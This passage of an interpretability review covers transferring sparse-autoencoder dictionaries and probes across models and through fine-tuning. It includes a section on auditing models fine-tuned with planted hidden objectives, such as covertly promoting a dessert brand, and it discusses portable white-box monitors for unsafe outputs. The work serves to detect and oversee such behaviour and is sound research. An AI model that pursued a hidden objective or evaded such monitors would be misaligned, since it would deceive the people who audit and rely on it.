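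The latent activations come entirely from the reference models, so a researcher must run all of those models on every passage. If the dessert latent is active, the reference models have represented desserts, but the new model may not have. Wu and Che therefore count an active latent as evidence about the new model only if they have further support, such as a strong direction in that model's decoder or an effect when they intervene.

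They built two atlases, one without Mistral 7B and one without Qwen 2.5 7B, then added the missing model to each. The atlases left 31% to 53% of the variance unexplained in the reference models, compared with 59% in Mistral and 73% in Qwen. Qwen's figure was still 53% when it was a reference model in the other atlas, so leaving it out accounts for only part of its unexplained variance. These percentages depend on the measure. For fine-tuned versions of Mistral with a decoder fitted in the same way, the paper gives an unexplained share of only about 12%. It does not explain the gap, although the larger figures were calculated separately for each dimension.

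Labels carried over by the decoder had some effect on behaviour. Wu and Che identified latents that distinguished refusing a harmful request from complying with it, then added the new model's directions for those latents. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 28% to 58% in Mistral and from 74% to 98% in Qwen. Neither model refused any of 100 harmless requests.

### Planted objectives in the residual

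Wu and Che tested whether the residual would reveal a behaviour absent from the reference models. They fine-tuned Mistral and Qwen to promote a fictional dessert brand, advocate Ptolemaic astronomy, or insert praise for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They fitted each decoder on neutral text so that it would not absorb the new behaviour. They then collected answers that showed the objective and answers that did not, trained a small dictionary on the residuals, and ranked its latents by the difference in average activation between the two sets.

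A latent for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs, three for each model. On Mistral, Wu and Che compared this result with two tools trained on the fine-tuned model. The best relevant latent ranked 12th on average in an ordinary sparse autoencoder and 9th in a crosscoder trained on Mistral and Llama.

Suppressing the six highest-ranked residual directions during generation reduced the share of answers that showed the objective from 100% to zero. Answers in the control set never showed the objective, with or without suppression. Wu and Che note that suppression can make answers generic, so they treat it as a diagnostic tool rather than a repair.

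The test supports the idea that the residual can contain a new behaviour, but an auditor would find one less easily than the test suggests. The ranking requires prompts that already bring out the objective, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which prompts to use. The residual dictionary's advantage over the other two tools may also come partly from its training text. Wu and Che trained it on the audit answers, and in the dessert test on Mistral, more than half of its training tokens came from answers to prompts that elicited the objective. The other two tools trained on 400 million tokens, far more than the few hundred answers contain. Training an ordinary dictionary on the same answers, without subtracting the atlas, would show how much the subtraction contributes.

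Wu and Che also examined an unmodified Qwen and found a group of residual latents for law-and-order framing, emergency powers and the suspension of media during unrest. Suppressing them reduced the share of answers with law-and-order framing from 100% to 42% on prompts chosen to elicit it, with almost no effect on 100 unrelated prompts. This finding depends on the choice of the atlas's reference models, which were all trained by Western organisations. If one of them had been more closely related to Qwen, the atlas might have included this framing. A more serious problem for audits is that a harmful tendency shared by every reference model would not appear in the residual.

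### Moving a probe through shared examples

A researcher who wants to monitor one property may need only a probe, and can carry it over without a dictionary. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each activation by its angles to the activations of a fixed set of example texts, called anchors. With $k$ anchors $a_1, \ldots, a_k$, an input $x$ becomes

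$$R(x) = \big(\theta(g(x), g(a_1)),\ \ldots,\ \theta(g(x), g(a_k))\big), \qquad \theta(u,v) = \arccos\frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

where $g(x)$ joins the activations from all layers into one long vector. Suppose that an activation in one model points at 30 degrees and two anchors point at 0 and 90 degrees. The activation's coordinates are then 30 and 60 degrees. If another model has the same arrangement turned by 45 degrees, the activation points at 75 degrees and the anchors at 45 and 135, so the coordinates are again 30 and 60.

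The number of coordinates depends only on the number of anchors, which was 300 or 600 in these experiments. Bakker and Louizos could therefore train a probe on one model and apply it unchanged to another with a different width and depth. The new model has to process the anchor texts once, but it needs no labelled examples and no learned map.

They tested this on six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In the first three rows below, the probe predicts the correct answer to a two-choice question before the model answers. In the last two, it detects unsafe responses, as judged by a separate safety model. Scores are AUROC, where guessing gives 0.5. Each moved probe is the one that did best on the other source models. The last column shows how much of the anchored probe's advantage over guessing remains after the move.

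| Dataset | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Anchored probe, moved | Advantage kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 | 100% |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.993 | 100% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 | 59% |
| BeaverTails (safety) | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 | 81% |
| Toxic-chat (safety) | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 | 90% |

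Bakker and Louizos report that moved probes keep at least 85% of this advantage on average, but the results differ widely between tasks. On BeaverTails, an ordinary probe trained on the new model wrongly ranks a random safe response above a random unsafe one 3.5% of the time. The moved probe does so 13.6% of the time, nearly four times as often, and its score varied considerably between seeds. The near-perfect results on exam and science questions may reflect a simple signal. If the model is usually right, a probe can do well by detecting which option the model is about to choose.

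On TruthfulQA, an anchored probe trained on the new model scored 0.891, so the angles to the anchors did contain the information. The moved probe failed because its weights were fitted to another model's arrangement of that information. A poor score after a move is therefore weak evidence that the new model doesn't represent a property.

### Building the labels into training

A developer can also train a model to use a set of labels from the start, instead of fitting labels to a finished model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, did this for Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters. No suitable list of concepts existed, so they extracted hundreds of millions of free-form tags from millions of documents and merged them into just over 33,000 concepts. They then trained an annotator to label passages with these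 concepts, and used it on more than a trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and academic prose.

Steerling has a concept module between its last transformer layer and the step that computes a score for each possible output token. Training rewards the model for predicting both the text and the concepts. Because a list can't cover everything, the module also includes unnamed concepts, which the model learns without labels. The output step is linear, so if the final vector is the sum of a named part $c$, an unnamed part $u$ and a remainder $e$, the score of token $y$ splits exactly:

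$$\ell_y = c \cdot W_y + u \cdot W_y + e \cdot W_y$$

Here $W_y$ is the vector of output weights for that token. A researcher can see how much each named concept contributed and strengthen or weaken a concept by editing its term. An ordinary sparse autoencoder doesn't guarantee this, because the model's later layers were not trained to use its latents.

Training models on the same annotations comes closest to a shared vocabulary by design, because any number of models can use the same numbered list of concepts. However, it doesn't help with existing models, and each label's meaning depends on the annotator. If the annotator mislabels irony as hostility, every model trained on those annotations will learn the same error under the same label. The concepts may also be too coarse, because the annotator labels chunks of text rather than individual tokens.

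The concept module seems to reduce performance moderately. Steerling's average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of open models of similar size, which had used roughly 2 to 16 times as much training compute. This comparison can't separate the effect of the module from the effect of using less compute. In a cleaner test, Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the module over a thousandfold range of compute and found a small penalty that stayed constant with scale. The module accounts for 4% of Steerling's parameters, a share that would fall in larger models.

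The loss of coverage depends on how much of the prediction passes through the unnamed concepts and the remainder. Madsen and colleagues report that models with more compute relied more on concepts and less on the remainder, and separated named from unnamed content more cleanly. But content that moves from the remainder into the unnamed concepts still has no name. The list of 33,000 concepts is about as long as SharedSAE's dictionary and far shorter than the 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4.

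### Whether human concepts fit the model

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, reject the assumption behind every approach so far, that a list of human descriptions can serve as the vocabulary. They start from the premise that people and models divide the world differently, so each has concepts the other lacks. They expect even apparently shared concepts to differ on close inspection. One example is a neuron OpenAI researchers found in 2017, whose activation tracked whether text was positive or negative. Calling it the "sentiment neuron" encourages people to assume that it matches human ideas of sentiment, while a new word would remind them that the match is only partial.

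Their best evidence comes from chess, where Schut and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any person, and taught them to four top grandmasters. This shows that a model can have useful concepts that experts lack but can learn. The result is less informative about language models, which learn mostly from human writing and so are more likely to use human categories.

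Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing words for such concepts. In a small demonstration, they kept a language model's weights fixed and trained only the embeddings of new words, using examples of preferred and rejected responses. One word controlled the length of answers, and another stood for what the model treated as a good response. These words aren't yet a shared vocabulary, because each embedding works only in the model it was trained for. A word's meaning in a second model would have to be tested like that of any other label.

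Hewitt and colleagues accept that existing words may be enough to describe a model's concepts if descriptions can be long, but argue that long descriptions are too cumbersome to combine with other ideas. In a searchable list of features, though, a paragraph can serve as a label. This part of the dispute is therefore more about convenience than about whether people can describe the model's concepts at all.

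They also reject the view that larger models will converge on human concepts, because they expect systems with superhuman abilities to move further away from them. Madsen and colleagues trained their models' concepts to match the human labels and found that the match improved with more compute. This shows that larger models learn a given set of human concepts better, but not which concepts a model would form without such training.

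A large residual would be consistent with Hewitt and colleagues' view but would not establish it, because the list might lack an ordinary human concept or the map to the new model might fit badly. Wu and Che's planted objectives were cases of a missing ordinary concept. The latent for the dessert brand was outside the atlas, yet anyone could describe it after reading the passages that activated it. Residual latents would be stronger evidence if they recurred across seeds and changed the model's predictions, but the labels people carefully wrote for them kept failing on new passages. A small residual would not refute the view either. A unit labelled "sentiment" could account for most of a model's activations on film reviews and still respond differently from a human reader to sarcasm, so a test of the label has to include texts on which the unit and the reader might disagree.

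## How well old dictionaries and probes work on a fine-tuned model

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. It can turn a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into a chat model that follows instructions. The fine-tuned model keeps the same layers, tokens and activation width, so researchers can apply an old dictionary or probe to it without a new encoder or a map between the two models' activations. The dictionary or probe will still return numbers, but fine-tuning may have changed what those numbers mean.

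### Base dictionaries on chat models

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, trained separate dictionaries for the base and chat versions of three models, each on a middle layer. They then replaced the chat model's activations with reconstructions from either dictionary and measured the model's loss on ordinary text, where a lower loss means better prediction.

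| Chat model | Loss, no dictionary | Loss, chat dictionary | Loss, base dictionary | Explained variance, chat dictionary | Explained variance, base dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1.70 | 1.78 | 1.80 | 69% | 61% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 2.99 | 3.42 | 3.23 | 76% | 59% |
| Gemma v1 2B | 3.13 | 3.19 | 10.12 | 79% | below zero |

In Mistral-7B, the base dictionary preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the chat dictionary, although it explained 8 percentage points less of the variance. In Qwen, the base dictionary preserved predictions better than the chat dictionary, although it explained 17 points less. Much of the variance that the base dictionary missed must have had little effect on the next token, so neither measure alone shows how well a dictionary transfers.

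The base model's dictionary failed on the chat version of Gemma v1 2B. Its reconstructions were less accurate than using the mean activation every time, so explained variance was negative. Substituting them into the model gave a loss of 10.12, close to the 12.45 from deleting the activations. Kissane and colleagues attribute the failure to the weights, which differed far more between the base and chat versions of this model than between other models and their fine-tuned versions.

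The table leaves out the fewer than 1% of tokens with unusually long activation vectors, mostly the marker that opens a text and some newlines. Base dictionaries reconstructed these tokens very badly, and including them lowered the base dictionary's explained variance on Mistral's chat version from 61% to 32%. To fix this, Kissane and colleagues trained the base dictionary on another 5 million tokens of chat-model activations. Its explained variance rose to 65%, compared with 69% for the chat dictionary they had trained from scratch on 800 million tokens. They did not check whether the retrained dictionary's latents were as easy to interpret, so the old labels would need testing again.

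These tests used text without chat formatting. On the Mistral chat model's own answers to about 50 instructions, the chat dictionary explained 54% of the variance and the base dictionary 50%. The base dictionary was still nearly as good as the chat dictionary, but neither worked well on conversation.

### New text and new weights

When a dictionary trained on a base model is applied to a chat model, both the weights and the text differ from those it was trained on. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They trained a TopK dictionary with 65,536 latents at each of three depths in each base model, using 2 billion tokens of web text. They then measured each dictionary's unexplained variance for the base model on web text, the base model on conversations,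 and the chat model on conversations.

Switching to conversations raised unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching to the chat model added another 2% to 3%. Galichin and colleagues don't say whether these are percentage points or relative increases. If a dictionary leaves 20% of the variance unexplained, a rise of 5 percentage points would bring that to 25%, but a relative rise of 5% only to 21%. The Qwen2.5 dictionaries got hardly any worse at either step, perhaps because Qwen's base models had already trained on many conversations.

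On either reading, the new text mattered more than the new weights in these models, but older results are mixed. When Kissane and colleagues kept the text the same and changed only the model, the base dictionary's explained variance fell from 68% to 61% for Mistral and from 74% to 59% for Qwen 1.5. Moving from ordinary text to the chat model's own answers then lowered it to 50% for Mistral and 57% for Qwen. The new text lowered explained variance more than the new weights did in Mistral, but less in Qwen. The effect of new weights therefore depends on the model and how its developer fine-tuned it.

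Galichin and colleagues also trained dictionaries on the chat models and found that the transferred dictionaries were about 9% worse, again without stating the unit. The chat dictionaries were trained on only a quarter as much text as the base dictionaries, so the comparison probably understates the benefit of training a new one.

### Whether the same latents stay active

A dictionary could rebuild the chat model's activations well while using different latents than it used for the base model. Galichin and colleagues propose that feature drift causes this, meaning that fine-tuning changes when and how strongly existing features activate without forming new ones. To test this, they ran the same web text through the base and chat versions of each model and kept the tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13% to 17% of tokens in the median model, depending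 on depth.

They then computed two ratios. With $\hat{x}_{\text{chat}}$ as the base dictionary's reconstruction of the chat activation, and $F_{\text{base}}$ and $F_{\text{chat}}$ as the sets of latents active on the same token in each model,

$$\text{explained ratio} = \frac{\text{MSE}(x_{\text{chat}},\, \hat{x}_{\text{chat}})}{\text{MSE}(x_{\text{chat}},\, x_{\text{base}})}, \qquad \text{intersection ratio} = \frac{|F_{\text{base}} \cap F_{\text{chat}}|}{|F_{\text{base}} \cup F_{\text{chat}}|}$$

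The explained ratio is below 1 if the reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is. It ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and Galichin and colleagues take this as evidence that the dictionary captures patterns specific to the chat model. But their choice of tokens makes a low ratio likely. Two activations of length 1 are a squared distance of 0.2 apart if their cosine is 0.9, and 0.4 apart if it is 0.8. A dictionary with a squared error of 0.2 on every token would therefore score 1 at the cutoff cosine of 0.9 and 0.5 at a cosine of 0.8, regardless of what fine-tuning had done.

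The intersection ratio, which is the Jaccard overlap between the two sets of active latents, ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Each model had 100 active latents, so the two models shared about 18 to 67. This is direct evidence that the same token activates different latents in the old dictionary after fine-tuning. It is weaker evidence of a systematic change, because the TopK rule can swap latents that are nearly tied for the last places. A useful comparison would add random noise to the base activations, matched in size to the change from fine-tuning, and measure how much the overlap falls.

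### Refusal in Gemma 2 2B

Galichin and colleagues also examined the refusal of harmful requests, a behaviour that fine-tuning introduces. Arditi and colleagues (2024) had earlier linked refusal in chat models to a single direction. This direction is the average activation on harmful instructions minus the average on harmless ones, measured just before the model starts its answer.

Galichin and colleagues used one dictionary to pick the 64 latents whose average activation was most elevated on harmful instructions in Gemma 2 2B, once from the chat model's activations and once from the base model's. For each set, they found the combination of decoder directions closest to the known refusal direction. Its cosine with that direction was 0.51 for the latents chosen from chat activations and 0.34 for those chosen from base activations. Only 5 latents appeared in both sets.

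Someone who used the base model to choose 64 latents for monitoring harmful requests would have missed 59 of the 64 that respond most in the chat model. Some of this mismatch may come from formatting. The chat model received each instruction inside its usual chat markers, while the base model received plain text followed by a line break, so the two readings came from different tokens.

Neither set comes close to reconstructing the whole direction. A cosine of 0.51 accounts for only about a quarter of the direction's squared length ($0.51^2 = 0.26$). The rest could be spread over many weaker latents, or the base dictionary could lack a direction for it.

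### Similar activations but different latents

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) compared activations with latents more directly. Chopra fine-tuned a fresh copy of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B on each of four tasks. Because the model already followed instructions, this fine-tuning may have changed it less than turning a base model into a chat model would. The dictionaries came from Gemma Scope 2, Google's public collection for the Gemma 3 models.

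The table gives the average cosine similarity between activations before and after fine-tuning, then the same measure for the vectors of latent activations in a dictionary of 262,144 latents.

| Fine-tuning task | Activations, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Latents, layer 7 | Latents, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
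| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak (refusing harmful requests) | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

At layer 22, tool calling changed the activations slightly more than refusal training did but changed the latents much less. A researcher who checked only the activations would have wrongly expected tool calling to change the latents more. For MultiNLI, the latent similarity fell to 0.740 after 400 training examples and kept falling until training ended at 2,000.

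The exact values are uncertain. Each test set had 100 examples, except the one for tool calling, which had 13, and tool calling also had only 50 training examples. The paper reports the same MultiNLI figure as 0.509 in its introduction and 0.557 in its table.

Chopra also looked up the labels of the latents that switched on or off most often when he shifted the original activations along the main directions of change. He concludes that refusal training mainly affects early layers, but his evidence is only that three directions stood out at layer 7 and one at layer 22. He cites counts of 30 latents and 10, which follow from this because his method selects ten latents for every direction that stands out. He also finds that fine-tuning disturbs features for computer code even in unrelated tasks, but this rests on only 4 of 10 latents for MultiNLI and 5 of 20 for GSM8K.

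### How a small turn can change many latents

Even at a cosine of 0.96, the new activation points about 16 degrees away from the old one. If it has length 1, its component along the old activation is 0.96 and its perpendicular component is 0.28, or 29% as long. That perpendicular component is easily large enough for latents to cross their thresholds.

Suppose a dictionary has two latents whose encoder and decoder directions lie in one plane, latent A at 0 degrees and latent B at 30 degrees. Both use JumpReLU with a threshold of 9.5, which sets any value below 9.5 to zero. Fine-tuning rotates an activation of length 10 from 7 degrees to 23 degrees.

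| | Angle of activation | Value for A | Value for B | Active latent | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 7° | 9.9 | 9.2 | A | 1.5 |
| After | 23° | 9.2 | 9.9 | B | 1.5 |

The two activations have a cosine of 0.96. The latent vectors are (9.9, 0) before and (0, 9.9) after, so their cosine is 0. Each value changed by only 0.7, but that was enough to switch one latent off and the other on.

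In a real dictionary, many latents are active at once and only some of them switch. If those that switch carry 44% of the squared latent activation and the rest stay the same, the latent cosine is 0.56, close to the MultiNLI result. Latents that stay active but change strength can also lower the cosine, and Chopra's similarity scores don't separate the two effects.

Activation similarity may also be high in Gemma 3 1B because the base model's activations all point in nearly the same direction, as Jeong found. Suppose every activation is the sum of a common vector of length 10 and a perpendicular, token-specific vector of length 3. Two unrelated tokens would then have a cosine of $100/109 = 0.92$. If fine-tuning leaves the common part unchanged and the cosine between a token's activations before and after fine-tuning is 0.96, the specific parts have a cosine of only 0.52. A sparse autoencoder's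 constant terms can absorb the common part, so the latents mostly reflect the specific part. Chopra could test this explanation by subtracting the average activation before computing the similarity.

How much this matters depends on the labels of latents A and B. If A stands for instructions in recipes and B for instructions in manuals, the model may represent much the same concept as before. Wide dictionaries contain many narrow variants like these because of feature splitting, so the change in meaning can be smaller than a low latent cosine suggests. Splitting probably doesn't fully explain the low cosines, since Chopra reports the same pattern for dictionaries with 16,384 and 65,536 latents.

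Chopra's results are thus compatible with those of Galichin and colleagues, who found that old dictionaries still rebuild activations fairly well and that many of the active latents differ. The example reproduces both findings, because the squared error is 1.5 before and after the switch.

### Good reconstruction is not proof of unchanged concepts

Galichin and colleagues reason that a low intersection ratio must come from a reallocation of features, since the dictionary still reconstructs activations well. They assume that the latents used in the reconstruction still match their labels, but dictionary training doesn't enforce this even on the original model. With 65,536 directions, the encoder can often find a combination close to a new activation, and those directions' old labels may be unrelated to what the model now represents.

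Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, show how far reconstruction and function can diverge by applying existing dictionaries to pruned versions of two Gemma models. Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero to reduce the computation needed to run it. It is a useful comparison for fine-tuning because it changes the model without further training. The results below are for Wanda, which removes the weights with the smallest product of weight size and typical input size. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next token as the equivalent number of equally likely options.

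| Model | Weights removed | Unexplained variance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | none | 1.1% | 64 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50% | 2.4% | 34,020 |
| Gemma 2 2B | none | 26.7% | 410 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 50% | 37.3% | 904 |

With half its weights pruned, Gemma 3 1B could barely predict text, yet its old dictionary still explained more than 97% of the variance. In Gemma 2 2B, reconstruction worsened much more, although perplexity only about doubled. Borobia and colleagues recommend that people who prune with Wanda keep their existing dictionaries, at least when they remove a moderate share of the weights. But the Gemma 3 result is better evidence that high explained variance doesn't guarantee a dictionary still works on a changed model.

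The existing dictionary probably left only 1.1% of the variance unexplained because a few entries of the activation have very large values. If those entries make up most of the variance and survive pruning, a dictionary can score well without capturing much else. Borobia and colleagues also trained their own dictionaries on Gemma 3 1B after rescaling every entry to the same variance. These left 37% unexplained, even though they used 64 active latents and the existing dictionary used about 11.

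Borobia and colleagues then compared new dictionaries trained on pruned models with those trained on the originals. When 30% of Gemma 3 1B's weights were pruned with Wanda, 67% of latents had a mutual best match with a cosine of at least 0.7. But two dictionaries trained from different seeds on the same model matched on only 1% to 4% of their latents. They argue that this gap shows they are measuring real effects of pruning. The high match is more likely due to their use of seed 0 for the comparisons between original and pruned models, since the dictionaries appear to have had the same starting weights.

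The dictionaries' shared starting point might also explain their most surprising result, that rarely active latents survive pruning better than common ones. In that comparison, 85% of the rarest fifth survived, compared with 35% of the most common fifth. Borobia and colleagues suggest that pruning destroys generic features and spares specialised ones. But training adjusts a latent mainly when it is active, so rare latents may stay closer to where both dictionaries began. Comparing dictionaries trained from different seeds would test this.

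### Predicting the effects of fine-tuning with the old dictionary

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, used old latents to predict the effects of fine-tuning, which should work poorly if the latents had lost their meaning. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 817 worked mathematics problems and measured how much each latent's activation changed. Of the dictionary's 28,672 latents, the 100 that changed most accounted for 25% of the total change. Setting the most-changed latents to zero sharply reduced the model's accuracy on mathematics, while zeroing random latents had little effect.

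Zhang and colleagues then tried to identify these latents before any fine-tuning. They compared each latent's activation on a problem with its activation on the same problem when worked examples came first in the prompt. If $h_j(x)$ is the activation of latent $j$ on problem $x$, and $h_j(c, x)$ is its activation after the examples $c$, the predicted change is

$$s_j = \mathbb{E}_x\big(h_j(c, x) - h_j(x)\big)^2$$

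Of the 100 latents with the highest $s_j$, 57 were also among the 100 that fine-tuning changed most. Two random sets of 100 would share about 0.35 latents on average. The overlap was much lower when Zhang and colleagues used the raw entries of the activations instead of latents.

To predict the effect on another subject, they repeated the calculation with questions and worked examples from that subject and added up the results for the 100 chosen latents. In each of three models, this score correlated at about 0.75 or more with the size of the actual change in accuracy across subjects in an exam benchmark. A simpler score, the sum of the latents' activations on the subject's questions, had a lower correlation, but still above 0.6.

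The correlations cover only the subjects with the largest and smallest changes, and leaving out the subjects in between tends to raise a correlation. The score predicts the size of the change in accuracy but not its direction. Accuracy nearly always fell. In the Qwen model, it fell by 9.8 percentage points for engineering and 0.2 for law.

The method did badly for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own answers instead of showing it correct ones, because the worked examples did not predict well which latents would change. When Zhang and colleagues substituted the latents that had actually changed, the score again correlated strongly with the change in accuracy, so the old dictionary still gave useful information about the new model.

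Comparing latents by index before and after fine-tuning assumes that each one keeps roughly the same meaning. Zhang and colleagues base this assumption on Lieberum and colleagues (2024), the Google DeepMind researchers who built Gemma Scope, who said that a latent usually continues to represent similar concepts after fine-tuning. The predictions fit that view for groups of 100 latents, but they don't test the label of any single latent.

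### Probes and steering vectors

A probe computes a weighted sum of an activation's entries, so fine-tuning changes its score only by moving the activation along the probe's direction. Suppose fine-tuning adds a perpendicular part of length 2.9 to an activation of length 10, which gives a cosine of 0.96 between the old and new activations. If that part lies along the direction of a probe with length 1, the score changes by 2.9. If it points in a random direction among Gemma 3 1B's 1,152 dimensions, the score typically changes by only $2.9/\sqrt{1152}$, or about 0.09. A probe can therefore keep working after a change that switches many latents on or off.

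However, fine-tuning moves activations more in some directions than in others. In Chopra's four tasks, a single direction accounted for 68% to 89% of the variance in the change at layer 7, and 17% to 33% at layer 22. A probe that points along such a direction may become unreliable even if most others still work. Fine-tuning can also add the same amount to the probe's score for every input. The probe would then rank inputs as well as before, but a monitor with a fixed threshold would raise too many alarms or too few.

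There is some direct evidence that directions remain useful after fine-tuning. Panickssery and colleagues (2023) found that steering vectors from the base version of Llama 2 also work on its chat version. Galichin and colleagues cite two later examples. Ward and colleagues (2025) identified a direction in a base model linked to backtracking, where a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. Fine-tuning for reasoning amplifies this direction. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on personality-specific data shifts a model along "persona vectors" that it already had. Researchers selected all these directions for their relevance to a particular behaviour, so we can't infer from them how often an arbitrary probe or steering vector would survive.

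Researchers can check a probe more easily than a dictionary, because they usually still have its labelled examples. They can run these through the fine-tuned model and compare the old probe's accuracy with that of a newly fitted one. Both probes must do badly before there is reason to think that the fine-tuned model no longer represents the property in a form that a linear probe can read.

Refitting both the dictionary and the classifier to a fine-tuned model doesn't guarantee better results. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to distinguish AI-written from human-written text. They adapted Gemma Scope dictionaries to either the original or the fine-tuned model and fitted a simple classifier to the latents from each. The last two columns show F1 scores out of 100.

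| Model under the dictionary | Active latents, layer 22 | Unexplained variance, layer 22 | Similar text | Unfamiliar text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74 | 13.8% | 92.6 | 92.2 |
| Fine-tuned | 7 | 5.2% | 97.5 | 76.1 |

The dictionary for the fine-tuned model reconstructed activations better with a tenth as many latents, but its classifier did much worse on unfamiliar text. The fine-tuned model itself scored only 75.2 on that text, so the poor result came mainly from the model. Dugan and colleagues did not test the unchanged dictionary on the fine-tuned model. On the original model, a classifier fitted to that dictionary's latents scored 88.9 on the unfamiliar text, well above the fully refitted version.

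## Which features fine-tuning adds, and which it reuses

A base model's dictionary often reconstructs the fine-tuned model's activations fairly well, although different latents become active. This may be because fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features activate and how strongly. Alternatively, fine-tuning may also create features the base model lacked, which the dictionary misses or approximates with unrelated latents.

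If fine-tuning reuses features, a direction computed from the base model's activations should also control the new behaviour in the fine-tuned model. If it creates features, some directions should help reconstruct only the fine-tuned model's activations. A feature could also keep its direction and its activations while later layers start to use it for something else.

### Sorting latents by decoder length

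In a crosscoder trained on a base model and its chat version, a latent that only the chat model uses should have a base direction with a length close to zero. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use this to score each latent $j$ by its relative decoder norm:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\big(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|,\ \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|\big)} + 1\right)$$

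If the chat direction has length 2, the score is 0.5 when the base direction also has length 2, 0.75 when it has length 1, and 0.975 when it has length 0.1. Minder and colleagues call a latent shared if it scores between 0.4 and 0.6, chat-only if it scores at least 0.9, and base-only if it scores at most 0.1.

Jiralerspong and Bricken instead divide one length by the sum of the two. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which adapts crosscoders to narrow fine-tuning, does the same. On that scale, lengths of 2 and 1 give 0.67 instead of 0.75, so cutoffs from different papers aren't interchangeable. Minder and colleagues' cutoff of 0.9 allows a base direction up to a fifth as long as the chat direction. At that limit, the score on Jiralerspong and Bricken's scale would be 0.83.

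Crosscoders with 73,728 latents were trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using both web text and conversations. With the usual L1 penalty, 3,176 latents were chat-only, 1,437 were base-only and 53,569 were shared. Taken at face value, these counts imply that about 4% of the dictionary represents features that chat training created.

### How shared features come to look exclusive

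Most of those 3,176 latents were not specific to the chat model. Minder and colleagues identified two ways the L1 penalty can give a latent a base direction of length zero even though the base model has the feature.

Complete shrinkage can happen when a feature is weaker in the base model. Suppose a feature adds 4 to the chat model's activations along some direction, but only 1 to the base model's. The penalty is proportional to the size of each rebuilt contribution. If $\lambda$ is 2.4, training shrinks each contribution by up to 1.2, beyond which the squared error would rise by more than the penalty falls. The chat contribution falls to 2.8 and the base contribution falls to zero. The latent then scores 1, the same as if the base model lacked the feature.

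In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one feature with a chat-only latent and a base-only latent. The L1 penalty adds the lengths of the two directions, so this pair has the same penalty as one shared latent. Decoupling can also hide a change in when a feature is active. If the two models use a feature in partly different contexts, an accurate description needs one latent for the contexts they share and one for each model's own contexts, but a chat-only latent and a base-only latent achieve the same loss as these three.

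Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In 60% of these pairs, the two latents were mostly active in different contexts. This is evidence for reuse, since both models have nearly the same direction but activate it on different text.

### Latent scaling

To detect these artefacts, Minder and colleagues measure how much of a supposedly chat-only latent is present in the base model. They take the latent's activations $f_j$ and its chat direction, and find the multiplier $\beta$ that best fits a target $y$ in each model $m$:

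$$\beta_j^m = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \big\|\beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - y_i^m\big\|^2, \qquad \nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}$$

The ratio $\nu$ is near 0 if the feature is absent from the base model and near 1 if it is equally strong in both. In the test for complete shrinkage, the target is the part of the activation that the other latents leave unexplained. In the example above, that part is 1 in the base model and 4 in the chat model, so $\nu$ is 0.25. In the test for decoupling, the target is the crosscoder's reconstruction, because a second latent would have rebuilt the feature there. Minder and colleagues count a latent as chat-specific if its shrinkage ratio is below 0.2 and its decoupling ratio is below 0.5, so the latent in the example does not qualify.

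Minder and colleagues then replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents. This removes the direct pressure to shorten decoder directions. It also discourages decoupling, because two latents for the same feature use two of the limited places. With BatchTopK, just 134 latents were chat-only and 5 were base-only, and most of the 134 passed both tests. To compare equal numbers, they took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative decoder norm. More of these were chat-specific than of the 3,176 from the L1 crosscoder, at every cutoff they used for the ratios. Two Llama 3 models showed the same pattern.

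The figure of 134 isn't a count of new features either, because a crosscoder with BatchTopK, like other crosscoders, favours shared latents. A latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model is chosen over one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. When Minder and colleagues selected the active latents separately for each model, the crosscoder produced more chat-only latents, but the additional ones were more affected by decoupling.

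### The chat-specific latents that remain
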